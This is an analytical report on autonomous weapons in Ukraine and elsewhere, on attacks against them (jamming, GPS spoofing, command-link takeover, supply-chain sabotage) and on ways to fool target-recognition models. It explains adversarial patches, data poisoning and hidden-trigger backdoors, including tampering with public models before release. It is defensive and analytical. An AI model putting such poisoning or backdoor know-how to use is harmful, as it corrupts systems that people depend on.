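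Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route near a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. She treats this as autonomous target selection and group decision-making. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the group. She is more cautious about the idea that the drones coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings, calling it an inference.

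On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts believe that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and select a propane tank on its own. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The Insider, Meduza and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) all relay the same New York Times investigation, so they do not independently confirm one another.

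The physical evidence is fairly good. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and the Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas. One Jetson Orin module was unencrypted, so the experts could read its terrain images and the code showing which objects it could recognise and attack. The newspaper's reporters photographed such modules in two other wrecks. Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, so outsiders have to trust Ukrainian investigators about that drone.

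The drone seems to count as autonomous under the UN characterization, which classifies a weapon by what it can do. A person had chosen the petrol station, arguably making its tanks a specific target group, but software trained to recognise propane tanks can presumably find them elsewhere. Both this drone and the later V2Us probably belong on the top step, although most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy.

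Attacks on Kyiv in early December 2026 are harder to classify. On December 3 a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in a block of flats. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, warned that electronic warfare cannot bring these drones down or redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). He said that a jammed drone normally keeps searching for a target until its fuel runs out, but that under another setting it strikes anywhere (*Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting). Only the first behaviour is autonomous target selection, because a drone that explodes wherever it happens to be has not selected a target.

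Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia was using the city to calibrate optical guidance and collecting damage data from residents' videos. Daylight helps ordinary cameras, but it also brings more people on to the streets, so the timing would suit a campaign of terror equally well.

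### Eight other states

Much of the evidence below is older than that from Ukraine, so the ratings are best read as minimums.

| State | System | Evidence | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Harpy loitering munition | In service for decades; it searches for radars and attacks them by itself | Fielded without approval, against radars |
| Turkey | Kargu-2 quadcopter | Its maker, STM, says an operator must authorise an attack | Fielded with approval; a higher rating is in dispute |
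| South Korea | Super aEgis II gun turret | Buyers have installed it at bases in the Middle East; an operator has to unlock it | Fielded with approval |
| India | Nagastra-1 loitering munition | The army received 120 in 2024; the operator can abort an attack | Fielded with approval |
| United Kingdom | Brimstone missile | British aircraft have fired it in combat in a mode that sorts targets by radar | Third or fourth, depending on use |
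| France | nEUROn uncrewed jet | It released a weapon over a Swedish test range in 2015 | Tested prototype |
| Germany | Helsing HX-2 strike drone | Helsing supplies Ukraine and says people make the critical decisions | Fielded with approval, on the maker's account |
| Australia | MQ-28 Ghost Bat uncrewed jet | It shot down a target drone in December 2025, with human authorisation | Tested prototype |

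Brimstone is the hardest to classify. Its radar seeker can search an area, compare what it detects with a stored profile of armoured vehicles, and choose a target. In September 2011, British Tornado jets fired about two dozen Brimstones at an armoured column near Sebha in Libya. If the crews had already identified the column, the missiles only chose which vehicles in it to hit, but missiles sent to search an area for tanks would select the targets themselves.

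### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters the year before, as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar withdrew from Tripoli. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". News outlets presented the attacks as perhaps the first time an autonomous weapon had killed people, although the panel had not attributed a particular death to a Kargu-2.

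STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. His denial is weak evidence, because STM had advertised the Kargu's autonomous abilities before the controversy gave it a reason to play them down. But the advertising does little to show what a particular drone did in Libya.

The panel's description fits several possible events. A pilot may have flown the drone all the way to its target, or marked a lorry and let the software complete the attack after the link failed. The drone may also have found a target by itself. The last two cases don't need a data link to complete the attack, but the machine selects the target only in the last. Wreckage could prove that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not which of these events happened.

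A flight log could settle the question if it recorded the operator's last command and when the software locked on to a target. If the lock came first and no approval followed, the software had selected the target without human input. Recovered software that could search for targets, together with radio recordings showing that the drone received no commands, would be good circumstantial evidence, and orders or testimony from the launch crew could add to it. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had some of this evidence. Nothing comparable is public for Libya, so an autonomous attack by the Kargu-2 there remains possible but unproven.

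### How the technology spreads

Exports spread autonomous weapons long before the current war. Israel sold the Harpy, which selects its own targets, to countries including China, India, South Korea and Turkey, so these countries obtained an autonomous weapon without having to build one. Ukraine now exports drones too. *U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the US military has ordered 1,320 more F10 attack drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones. The order is evidence of demand for drones from a country at war, but it does not show that the F10 is autonomous.

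The computers are even easier to obtain than the weapons. The image-matching navigation unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms and has a 25-megahertz processor. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN report that a board the size of a credit card can now do the same job, and that Russia has put a module of this kind, called Susanin, into several types of drone. Finding and classifying targets takes a more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell these modules in Russia but cannot track every resale. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian S-71M cruise missile with markings from March 2025, well after the West imposed broad export controls.

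Bondar traced 705 components that could support AI in Russian drones. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Chinese firms made less than 9% of all the components, but China has become the main channel for restricted chips designed by companies in other countries. Controls on Chinese manufacturers would therefore miss most of these parts. The count doesn't measure how many autonomous weapons Russia has, because the same processor can stabilise a camera or select a target.

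Software crosses borders even more easily. Ukrainian developers have retrained public models on combat footage, and the V2U's recognition network was also adapted from a free model. Russia adapts larger open models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military software. The AI in ZALA's Lancet appears to share its architecture with the company's civilian software, which inspects energy infrastructure and detects fires.

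Captured equipment can give an enemy both the parts list and the software. The unencrypted module from Zaporizhzhia let Ukrainian experts see what a Russian drone could recognise, and anyone with a working copy could study the trained network or build on it. Ukraine also publishes details of the components it recovers, which helps customs officers but could also help drone builders.

Battlefield data may be harder to replace than any of these. In January 2026 Fedorov announced plans to let allies train AI models on Ukraine's combat data. The footage shows camouflaged vehicles, smoke and wreckage that a peacetime test range cannot easily reproduce. But much of it comes from cheap analogue cameras, and more footage of the same quality may not help a model distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that a model could tell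 a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved either of those problems.

Wartime alliances combine several of these routes. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones and the expertise to make them. Russian engineers improved the drones' navigation and resistance to jamming, and put AI components in some. The technology then reportedly returned to Iran, which used Russian-made versions against the United Arab Emirates in 2026. India's role is mostly commercial. Bondar cites 2024 reporting that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, including servers with advanced Nvidia chips. These servers can train models but are far too large to fit in a small drone.

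### Does competition make full autonomy inevitable?

According to the arms-race argument, competition will push armies to give up human approval even if they would all prefer to keep it. The argument first assumes that a drone that selects its own targets fights better than one that waits for a person. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because pilots had chosen the targets for the drones whose hit rates rose from 20% to 80%. The rise shows only the value of drones being able to steer without a link to the pilot.

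Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that large numbers of cheap weapons can outweigh even a 25% error rate. Suppose an army launches 100 drones with terminal guidance and 80 hit the targets their pilots marked. If the drones choose their own targets instead and a quarter of their 80 hits are on the wrong object, the army gets 60 useful hits and 20 mistakes, which is worse than keeping the pilots. But if jamming or distance prevents the pilots from marking targets, the army would get no hits without autonomous targeting. Whether numbers outweigh errors also depends on how much the mistakes harm the attacker, which may be very little over an enemy city and a great deal near its own trenches.

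The argument also assumes that rivals cannot verify each other's restraint. This is its strongest premise, because an army could update a drone's software as soon as the inspectors left, and other governments might find proof of the change only in wreckage after an attack.

An army that fears a rival's autonomous weapons does not have to respond with the same kind. Chips and software make these weapons cheap to copy, but the army can also counter autonomous drones with interceptors, or use fibre-optic drones that keep its own pilots in control. Faster attacks create pressure to automate defence. However, an interceptor that selects incoming drones over open country poses much less danger to civilians than a weapon that targets people, and an army can build such interceptors without having to build weapons that target people.

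Armies also have military reasons to hold back from full autonomy, because commanders want to know what a weapon will hit, especially when their own soldiers are nearby or munitions are scarce. In Afghanistan, British rules of engagement effectively ruled out Brimstone's radar-only mode because crews could not confirm which vehicle it would strike, so Britain added laser guidance. The Harop, Israel's successor to the Harpy, has a camera and an operator who can choose a target or abort the attack. An engineer at the maker of South Korea's Super aEgis II told the BBC in 2015 that the original turret could fire automatically, but that customers had asked for safeguards. Valle judges that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily.

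These reasons can weaken as recognition improves, and they matter least to an army that cares little about whom it hits. In March 2025 Bondar insisted that nobody had deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine, according to GZERO's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Thirteen months later she judged that Russia probably had. Ukraine has also become less restrained. The Kyiv Independent had seen no chance that Ukraine's long-range drones would soon select their own targets, because they flew for so long over Russian cities and civilians. By July 2026 Ukraine was testing autonomous target selection in Crimea.

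## Jamming, spoofing and break-ins

Jamming has pushed Ukraine and Russia towards drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, but those drones still depend on navigation signals, software and suppliers, all of which an enemy can attack. News reports tend to use "hacking" for at least four kinds of attack: drowning out a signal the weapon needs (jamming), sending it a false signal (spoofing), taking over the link that carries its orders, and breaking into its software, sometimes through a supplier. An enemy can also disguise an object so that the recognition software misidentifies it, which requires no access to the weapon's radios or computers.

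### Blocking a signal

Jamming works best against weak signals. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because its signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are extremely faint on arrival.

Jamming blocks a weapon's signals without giving the attacker control of it. The weapon's response depends on which signal it has lost and how its designers planned for the loss. A drone that loses its pilot may return home, land, circle, carry on to stored coordinates or start looking for a target itself. Any jammer can disarm a drone that abandons its mission whenever it loses contact, but if the drone carries on, the jammer has cut off the only person who could have called off the attack. The jet-powered drones that Russia sends against Kyiv apparently carry on after losing contact.

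Fibre-optic cable protects the pilot's link completely. Radio links can resist jamming by switching frequencies or by using directional aerials, which filter out noise from other directions. Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its acceleration and rotation. Jammers cannot interfere with this method, but small errors add up over a long flight. A camera that matches the ground to stored pictures can correct the drift, but it needs a clear view and recognisable terrain, so it is little help over the sea or above cloud.

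### Faking a signal

A satellite receiver works out its position from differences in the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A spoofer transmits stronger imitations of these signals with altered timings, and the receiver calculates a position that is wrong but looks normal.

Suppose false signals place a drone 10 kilometres east of its true position. The autopilot compensates by flying 10 kilometres west. If the reported position is the true position plus an error *e*, an autopilot aiming for a target at *t* will take the drone to *t* − *e* and log an arrival at *t*. If the weapon selects its own targets, spoofing moves the whole area it searches, which is how the hypothetical drone described earlier came to kill soldiers on its own side.

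Encrypted military navigation signals are much harder to counterfeit than civilian ones. A drone can also check its satellite position against other evidence. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) reviews detectors that compare this position with the drone's video or motion sensor data. But a drone that detects a fake satellite signal and rejects it is no better off than a jammed one, and if it responds by flying home, it needs another way to find home.

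### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace

Since March 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones aimed at targets in Russia have repeatedly come down in the Baltic states, which are NATO members. In March they hit all three countries, and one struck a power plant chimney. On May 7, two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty oil tanks but injured nobody, according to Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned three days later.

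On May 19 a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another drone, probably Ukrainian, over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had done so. The next day a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters and closed the airport (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). Russia launched the drone that wounded two people in Galați, Romania, on May 29, so that incident is not part of this series.

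Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones in Latvia were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia now had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. The false signals reached as far as 450 kilometres, he said in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). Moscow has frequently denied such accusations.

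There is little reason to doubt that someone is disrupting satellite navigation around the Baltic. Kuliesius says online bus timetables in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda stop working when the interference peaks, especially during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. The 450-kilometre range is less certain, and Kuliesius did not explain how anyone had measured it. Navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so at that distance the Earth's curvature hides a transmitter on the ground from anything flying below about 10 kilometres. The range is therefore plausible for airliners but not for strike drones, which usually fly much lower. If spoofing diverted the drones that hit Rēzekne, the false signals probably came from transmitters nearer their route, which a count of antennas in Kaliningrad would not include.

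It is unclear whether Russia is aiming the drones at NATO countries. Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia does this on purpose. The statement carries some weight because it was an embarrassing admission, but Ukraine also has an interest in blaming Russia rather than its own navigation equipment. A transmitter that protects a Russian port by giving every nearby receiver a false position would push drones off course without its operators choosing where they land. To bring a drone down on a particular depot, the transmitter's operators would have to know the drone's programmed destination. Jamming followed by navigational drift could also take a drone over the border. Navigation logs from a wreck might settle the question, because a jammed receiver records no position, while a spoofed one records an apparently valid position that disagrees with the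 motion sensors.

The drones were far off course, yet they hit oil tanks, which Ukraine often attacks in Russia. They may have carried software that recognised the tanks, although this is speculation. If so, the software worked, but the drones were in the wrong country.

Russia's explanation for Ukrainian drones over the Baltic is that the Baltic states are enabling the attacks. Its deputy foreign minister, Mikhail Galuzin, made this accusation in *Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Even if it were true, it would not explain a strike on a Latvian depot.

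The incursions continued on the night before November 11, when at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia. One of the resulting alerts covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). It is unclear how many of these incursions spoofing explains, but Ukraine had not found a reliable remedy in eight months.

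### Taking over the command link

An attacker who takes over the command link can give orders in the operator's place while the weapon continues to work normally. This gives the attacker more control than jamming or spoofing does, because the attacker can set a new destination, change the flight mode or perhaps choose a new target.

An attacker can forge an order, alter a genuine one on its way to the drone, or record a genuine one and send it again later (a replay attack). Encryption alone does not stop replays, because the drone can still decrypt a recorded message. A safer link adds to each message a code that only someone with the secret key can compute, and a serial number that the drone accepts only once.

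Language models can help attackers forge drone messages. Tufekci and Tunc describe Net-GPT, an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to imitate the messages between a drone and its ground station. The better model reached a prediction accuracy of 95.3%. Such imitations could fool a link that accepts any well-formed message, but imitating the protocol does not help an attacker compute an authentication code without the key.

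Tufekci and Tunc's defence is a neural network that runs on the drone and checks whether each command and sensor reading fits what came before. On a home-built drone, it detected spoofing, altered commands, replays and floods of fake messages with 98% accuracy. When it detects an attack, it drops the suspicious command and can send the drone home, land it or shut down its communications. These responses make sense for a delivery drone, one of the uses Tufekci and Tunc have in mind, but are more awkward for a weapon, because an enemy could trigger the alarm on purpose to send it home. A false order that changes only the target's coordinates might also look ordinary to the network.

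These defences on the link help little if the attacker controls the operator's computer. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, point out that a drone's ground station has its own operating system and software. An intruder there can send orders with valid codes, which the drone would normally accept.

### Getting into the software

An intruder who alters a weapon's software can make it do almost anything its hardware allows. The intruder could change the target list, disable the abort command or make the weapon reveal its position. The change could stay dormant until a certain date, and operators might not notice it before then.

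An intruder can reach a weapon indirectly through a supply-chain attack, which Mraz (2026), in *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, defines as targeting an outside supplier to reach the systems that depend on it. Tufekci and Tunc cite a contractor who hid a "time bomb" in the software of drone pilots' goggles, so that the goggles failed at a preset time. Digital signatures on software updates would stop a stranger from substituting a false update, but not necessarily a contractor like this one, because a signature proves only who released the software. Armies also need people to inspect the code and review activity logs, and barriers that isolate a compromised program from the others.

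The best-known official audit, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), suggests that the Pentagon often lacked these basics. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed security tests of American weapons from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found flaws serious enough to threaten the mission in nearly all the weapons then under development, according to CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems*. In one case, highlighted in AFCEA's *GAO*, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control in a day. Poor passwords and unencrypted communications were among the causes.

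The testers were also hard to notice. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without detection, and another escaped notice despite being deliberately "noisy". When a third team rebooted a system, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. If the operator of an autonomous weapon cannot tell an attack from an ordinary fault, they will not know when to stop using the weapon.

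These results are old, and GAO warned that developers may fix a flaw before the weapon enters service. But the tests may also have understated the danger. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years on the same weapon. Many officials responsible for weapons told GAO their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been assessed for security.

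### The Army's battlefield network

Some of the same weaknesses appeared in a new US Army system in 2025. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a network that collects data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles and shows commanders a shared picture of the battle. Commanders use it to help decide what to attack, so an intruder who could move a marker on its map might send a weapon to the wrong place even if the weapon itself were secure. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

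In a memo signed on September 5, 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, told officials to treat the prototype as "very high risk". According to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo*, Chiulli thought an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being noticed. The memo reads, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did.

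The network also ran outside companies' applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One contained 25 severe flaws, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that the Army still had to assess. The memo also describes a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

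Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir's spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Neither statement contradicts the memo, because Anduril did not deny that the flaws had existed, and Palantir answered only for its own product, while the memo was about the whole network, including other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the process of finding and fixing flaws. He said in an updated Reuters story (2025) that many fixes had taken days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

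In December 2025, a draft defence bill would have withheld half of the programme's development money until Congress had more evidence that the system worked (The Washington Times, 2025). Testing continued, and in June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, the part of NGC2 that supplies data to every application, while Palantir remained a partner (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). On July 29 the Army declared the system ready to field across the force, but the general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, 2026).

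There are signs of better security. By August, officials said they were scanning new software continuously and assessing every application before admitting it. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). This is a real change from September 2025, when the Army could not see what users were doing. But the account comes from the Army itself, and the system has more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers.

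GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), published on August 20, criticises the Army for having no detailed delivery schedule and no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost, but it is not a security audit. It cites an Army evaluation of a test held in January and February 2026. That evaluation listed a review of NGC2's vulnerabilities among the tasks for later tests. The Army may have finished the review before its July announcement, but it has published no results comparable to the 2025 memo.

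In September 2026, III Armored Corps began receiving a basic version of NGC2, becoming the first unit to replace an older network with it under a new delivery process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). A month later, the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*), each of which is another possible way for attackers to break in. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but the officer in charge of the rollout says its pace depends on money (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

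### Can anyone hack a weapon with no radio link?

A fully autonomous weapon has no pilot's signal for an enemy to jam or use to send false orders. People sometimes argue that this makes it immune to hacking, but an attacker could still sabotage it before launch. Without a link, however, the attacker could not adjust the plan once the weapon was in the air.

But a weapon without a command link may still receive satellite navigation signals, and spoofing works on any receiver that accepts them without checking their source. Technicians also load its programs, maps and target profiles through cables, memory cards or maintenance computers, and each of these can carry altered code. The time bomb in the drone goggles needed no outside instructions once installed. One of the weapons in GAO's 2018 audit kept out remote users but not insiders or "near-siders", meaning people close to the equipment.

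GAO's audit gives little idea of how common such weaknesses are, because the test teams generally did not attack devices without an internet connection and the tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. These routes of attack matter most for a weapon without a communications link.

Removing the command link also makes a successful attack harder to deal with, because the owner cannot see that the weapon is off course, call it back or tell the rest of the batch to stop. It protects against a nearby enemy with a transmitter, but the owner has to place more trust in everyone who handled the weapon beforehand.

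### Proving that software is secure

Testing can find flaws, but it cannot show that none remain, because nobody can try every input. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must or must not do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code complies for every input the proof covers. A computer checks each step of the proof.

DARPA tried this on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One test vehicle was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer around seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness. The core keeps programs in separate compartments, so a compromised camera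 program, for example, cannot interfere with the flight-guidance software.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew again with a safety pilot on board, and testers attacked it in flight with hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, report that the attacks disabled some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight. The engineers had assumed that an intruder would get in and had limited what the intruder could reach. Because the virus did not arrive by radio, this was also a good test of the no-link argument.

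The proof assumes that the processor works as described, so a sabotaged chip could undermine it. It covers the operating-system core and the separation between programs, but not everything that runs on top. A verified autopilot would still follow a false navigation signal to the wrong country. Proving that code matches its specification also doesn't catch errors in the specification itself, such as a misstatement of the law.

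The other obstacle has been the amount of work required. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, and most weapons contain far more code. AI began to change this in 2026. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and patching bugs. The properties are narrow. For example, one set of proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. The proofs did not cover weapons, but GAO noted in 2018 that many weapons rely on open-source software, so armies could benefit without verifying everything themselves.

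AI also finds flaws faster than organisations can comfortably repair them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the patching of flaws that AI had found. Enemies can use similar tools to search for flaws in captured software, such as the unencrypted module from Zaporizhzhia. An army can update a connected network within hours, but to fix a drone that has no network connection and has spent five years in a depot, a technician has to unbox it, connect it to a computer by cable and trust that computer.

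## Deceiving the recognition software, and flaws shared by every copy

Engineers can formally prove that target-recognition software never crashes, but not that it recognises tanks, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a tank. Developers instead train a model on labelled pictures, and an enemy can exploit the difference between what the model learned from those pictures and what a tank actually is.

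### How a model recognises a target

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through further layers of the same kind. The last layer produces a score for each label, such as "tank" or "bus". During training, software compares these scores with the correct labels and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over thousands of pictures.

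This procedure does not make the network rely on the features a soldier would use. If most tanks in the training pictures stood on churned mud, for example, mud may raise the score for "tank". UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) uses "brittleness" for the problems caused by relying on very specific features.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on radar recognition, the general principle is to take a picture *x* with the correct label *y* and search for the change *δ* that maximises the model's loss, *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where *f* is the model and *L* the loss. The attacker limits how far any pixel may change so that the picture still looks the same.

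Tiny changes to a picture can be enough to deceive the software because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 picture, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each pixel by 1% of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. If the attacker instead chooses each change to oppose its pixel's weight, every change lowers the score, and the total drop is 65,536 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 6.6. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in many classifiers, that drop takes the model from 95% confidence in "tank" to less than 3%. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave enough like a weighted sum for the same approach to work.

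### Methods of attack and the access they need

An attacker can try to deceive an enemy weapon by changing the scene in front of its camera, or by interfering while the owner is still training the model. Both are usually easier than editing pixels inside the weapon, which an attacker can rarely do.

| Method | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Sets out a dummy that resembles a target | None to the weapon, only a rough idea of its target profile |
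| Physical patch | Puts a specially computed pattern on or near a real object | Access to the object, plus the model or a similar one to compute the pattern |
| Digital adversarial example | Alters the picture after the camera has taken it | The data feed between camera and model |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves | The training database, or control over scenes the owner films for training |
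| Hidden trigger | Trains the model to misbehave only when a chosen object appears | The training data, the training process, or a public model that the owner adapts |
| Model theft | Copies the model, or trains an imitation on its answers | A captured weapon, the model file, or many chances to test inputs |

Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses of war under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, so every army should expect them. An adversarial patch differs from ordinary camouflage because the attacker computes its pattern to fool a recognition model, and it may look like coloured noise to a person.

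Most experiments try to hide an object from recognition software, but a few try to make it detect a false one. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes 3D-printed shapes that software classified as vehicles and posters on the road that made detectors report objects that weren't there. Hiding a tank from a weapon protects the tank, but creating a false target could make the weapon attack a place where there are only civilians. That risk matters more for the laws of war, yet researchers have studied it less.

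Software that recognises targets in radar pictures can also be fooled. *ARMOR* argues that radar pictures are noisy and low in contrast, which makes radar classifiers more sensitive to small changes than classifiers for ordinary photographs. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) finds that effective changes to radar pictures often have to be more visible, because the pictures contain so little information. Both can be true, since a classifier may be easy to fool with a change that a human analyst would also notice. An attacker on the ground has to alter radar echoes rather than colours, so a pattern printed on paper will not work.

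Hidden triggers, also called backdoors, are harder to find by testing, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *DETOUR* (2026) used a mug as the trigger, with training pictures that showed it from several angles, in many places and at many sizes, so that it would still work at different distances from the camera. *BadDet+* (2026) reviews attacks that made a detector ignore people wearing a particular T-shirt, and notes that artificial triggers, such as a pattern pasted into a picture, often work poorly on real objects. The field is still at an early stage, according to *CIS-BA* (2025), but attackers could plausibly get the access they need in war. Builders of cheap drones on both sides in Ukraine adapt free public models, so someone who tampers with a popular model before release could affect weapons without any contact with their makers.

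Model theft makes other attacks easier, although it doesn't itself cause a weapon to err. An enemy with a copy of the model can try thousands of patterns in private and use only those that fool it best.

### Printed patterns seen from above

The two experiments closest to a drone attack reached different results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patterns to fool the YOLOv3 detector, using full knowledge of its weights. One version covered much of a car's roof, and another surrounded the car with printed strips. They report filming 7,351 video frames of three real cars, from about 40 metres up a tall building and from a drone at about 60 metres. With the patterns in place, the detector's average confidence score for an object being present fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level.

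The strips worked best in computer tests, where they cut confidence by 85.5%, but the roof pattern generally worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoiled their effect, whereas a pattern on the roof moves with the car. Their table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the two papers may describe the same measurements and should not count as independent confirmation. Lower confidence also doesn't always make the detector miss a car. If it reports anything scoring above 50%, a car that normally scores 90% goes unreported when its score falls to 20% of that (18%), but is still reported at 75% of it (67.5%).

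Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, set more realistic limits by allowing only colours that a particular printer could reproduce and only a decal that fitted on one flat panel. In simulated pictures taken from almost overhead, the attack's success rate against one model fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Viewing the vehicle from the side also weakened the attack.

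They then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to represent flight. In the 21 comparisons within the simulated range of heights, the decal never made the detector miss the vehicle. The only success came at a closer distance, outside that range. This result is evidence against a highly reliable attack, but 21 comparisons are too few to rule out one that works occasionally. An attack with a true success rate of 13.3% would still fail 21 times in a row one time in 20, and the simulation had predicted a rate of 12.1%.

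Some of the more dramatic demonstrations depend on fitting a pattern to a single picture. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues fitted a pattern to one picture, with no printing limits, and it erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. A pattern that had to work on many vehicles erased only 6.5%. The second figure is the relevant one because a truck cannot be repainted for every frame a drone records.

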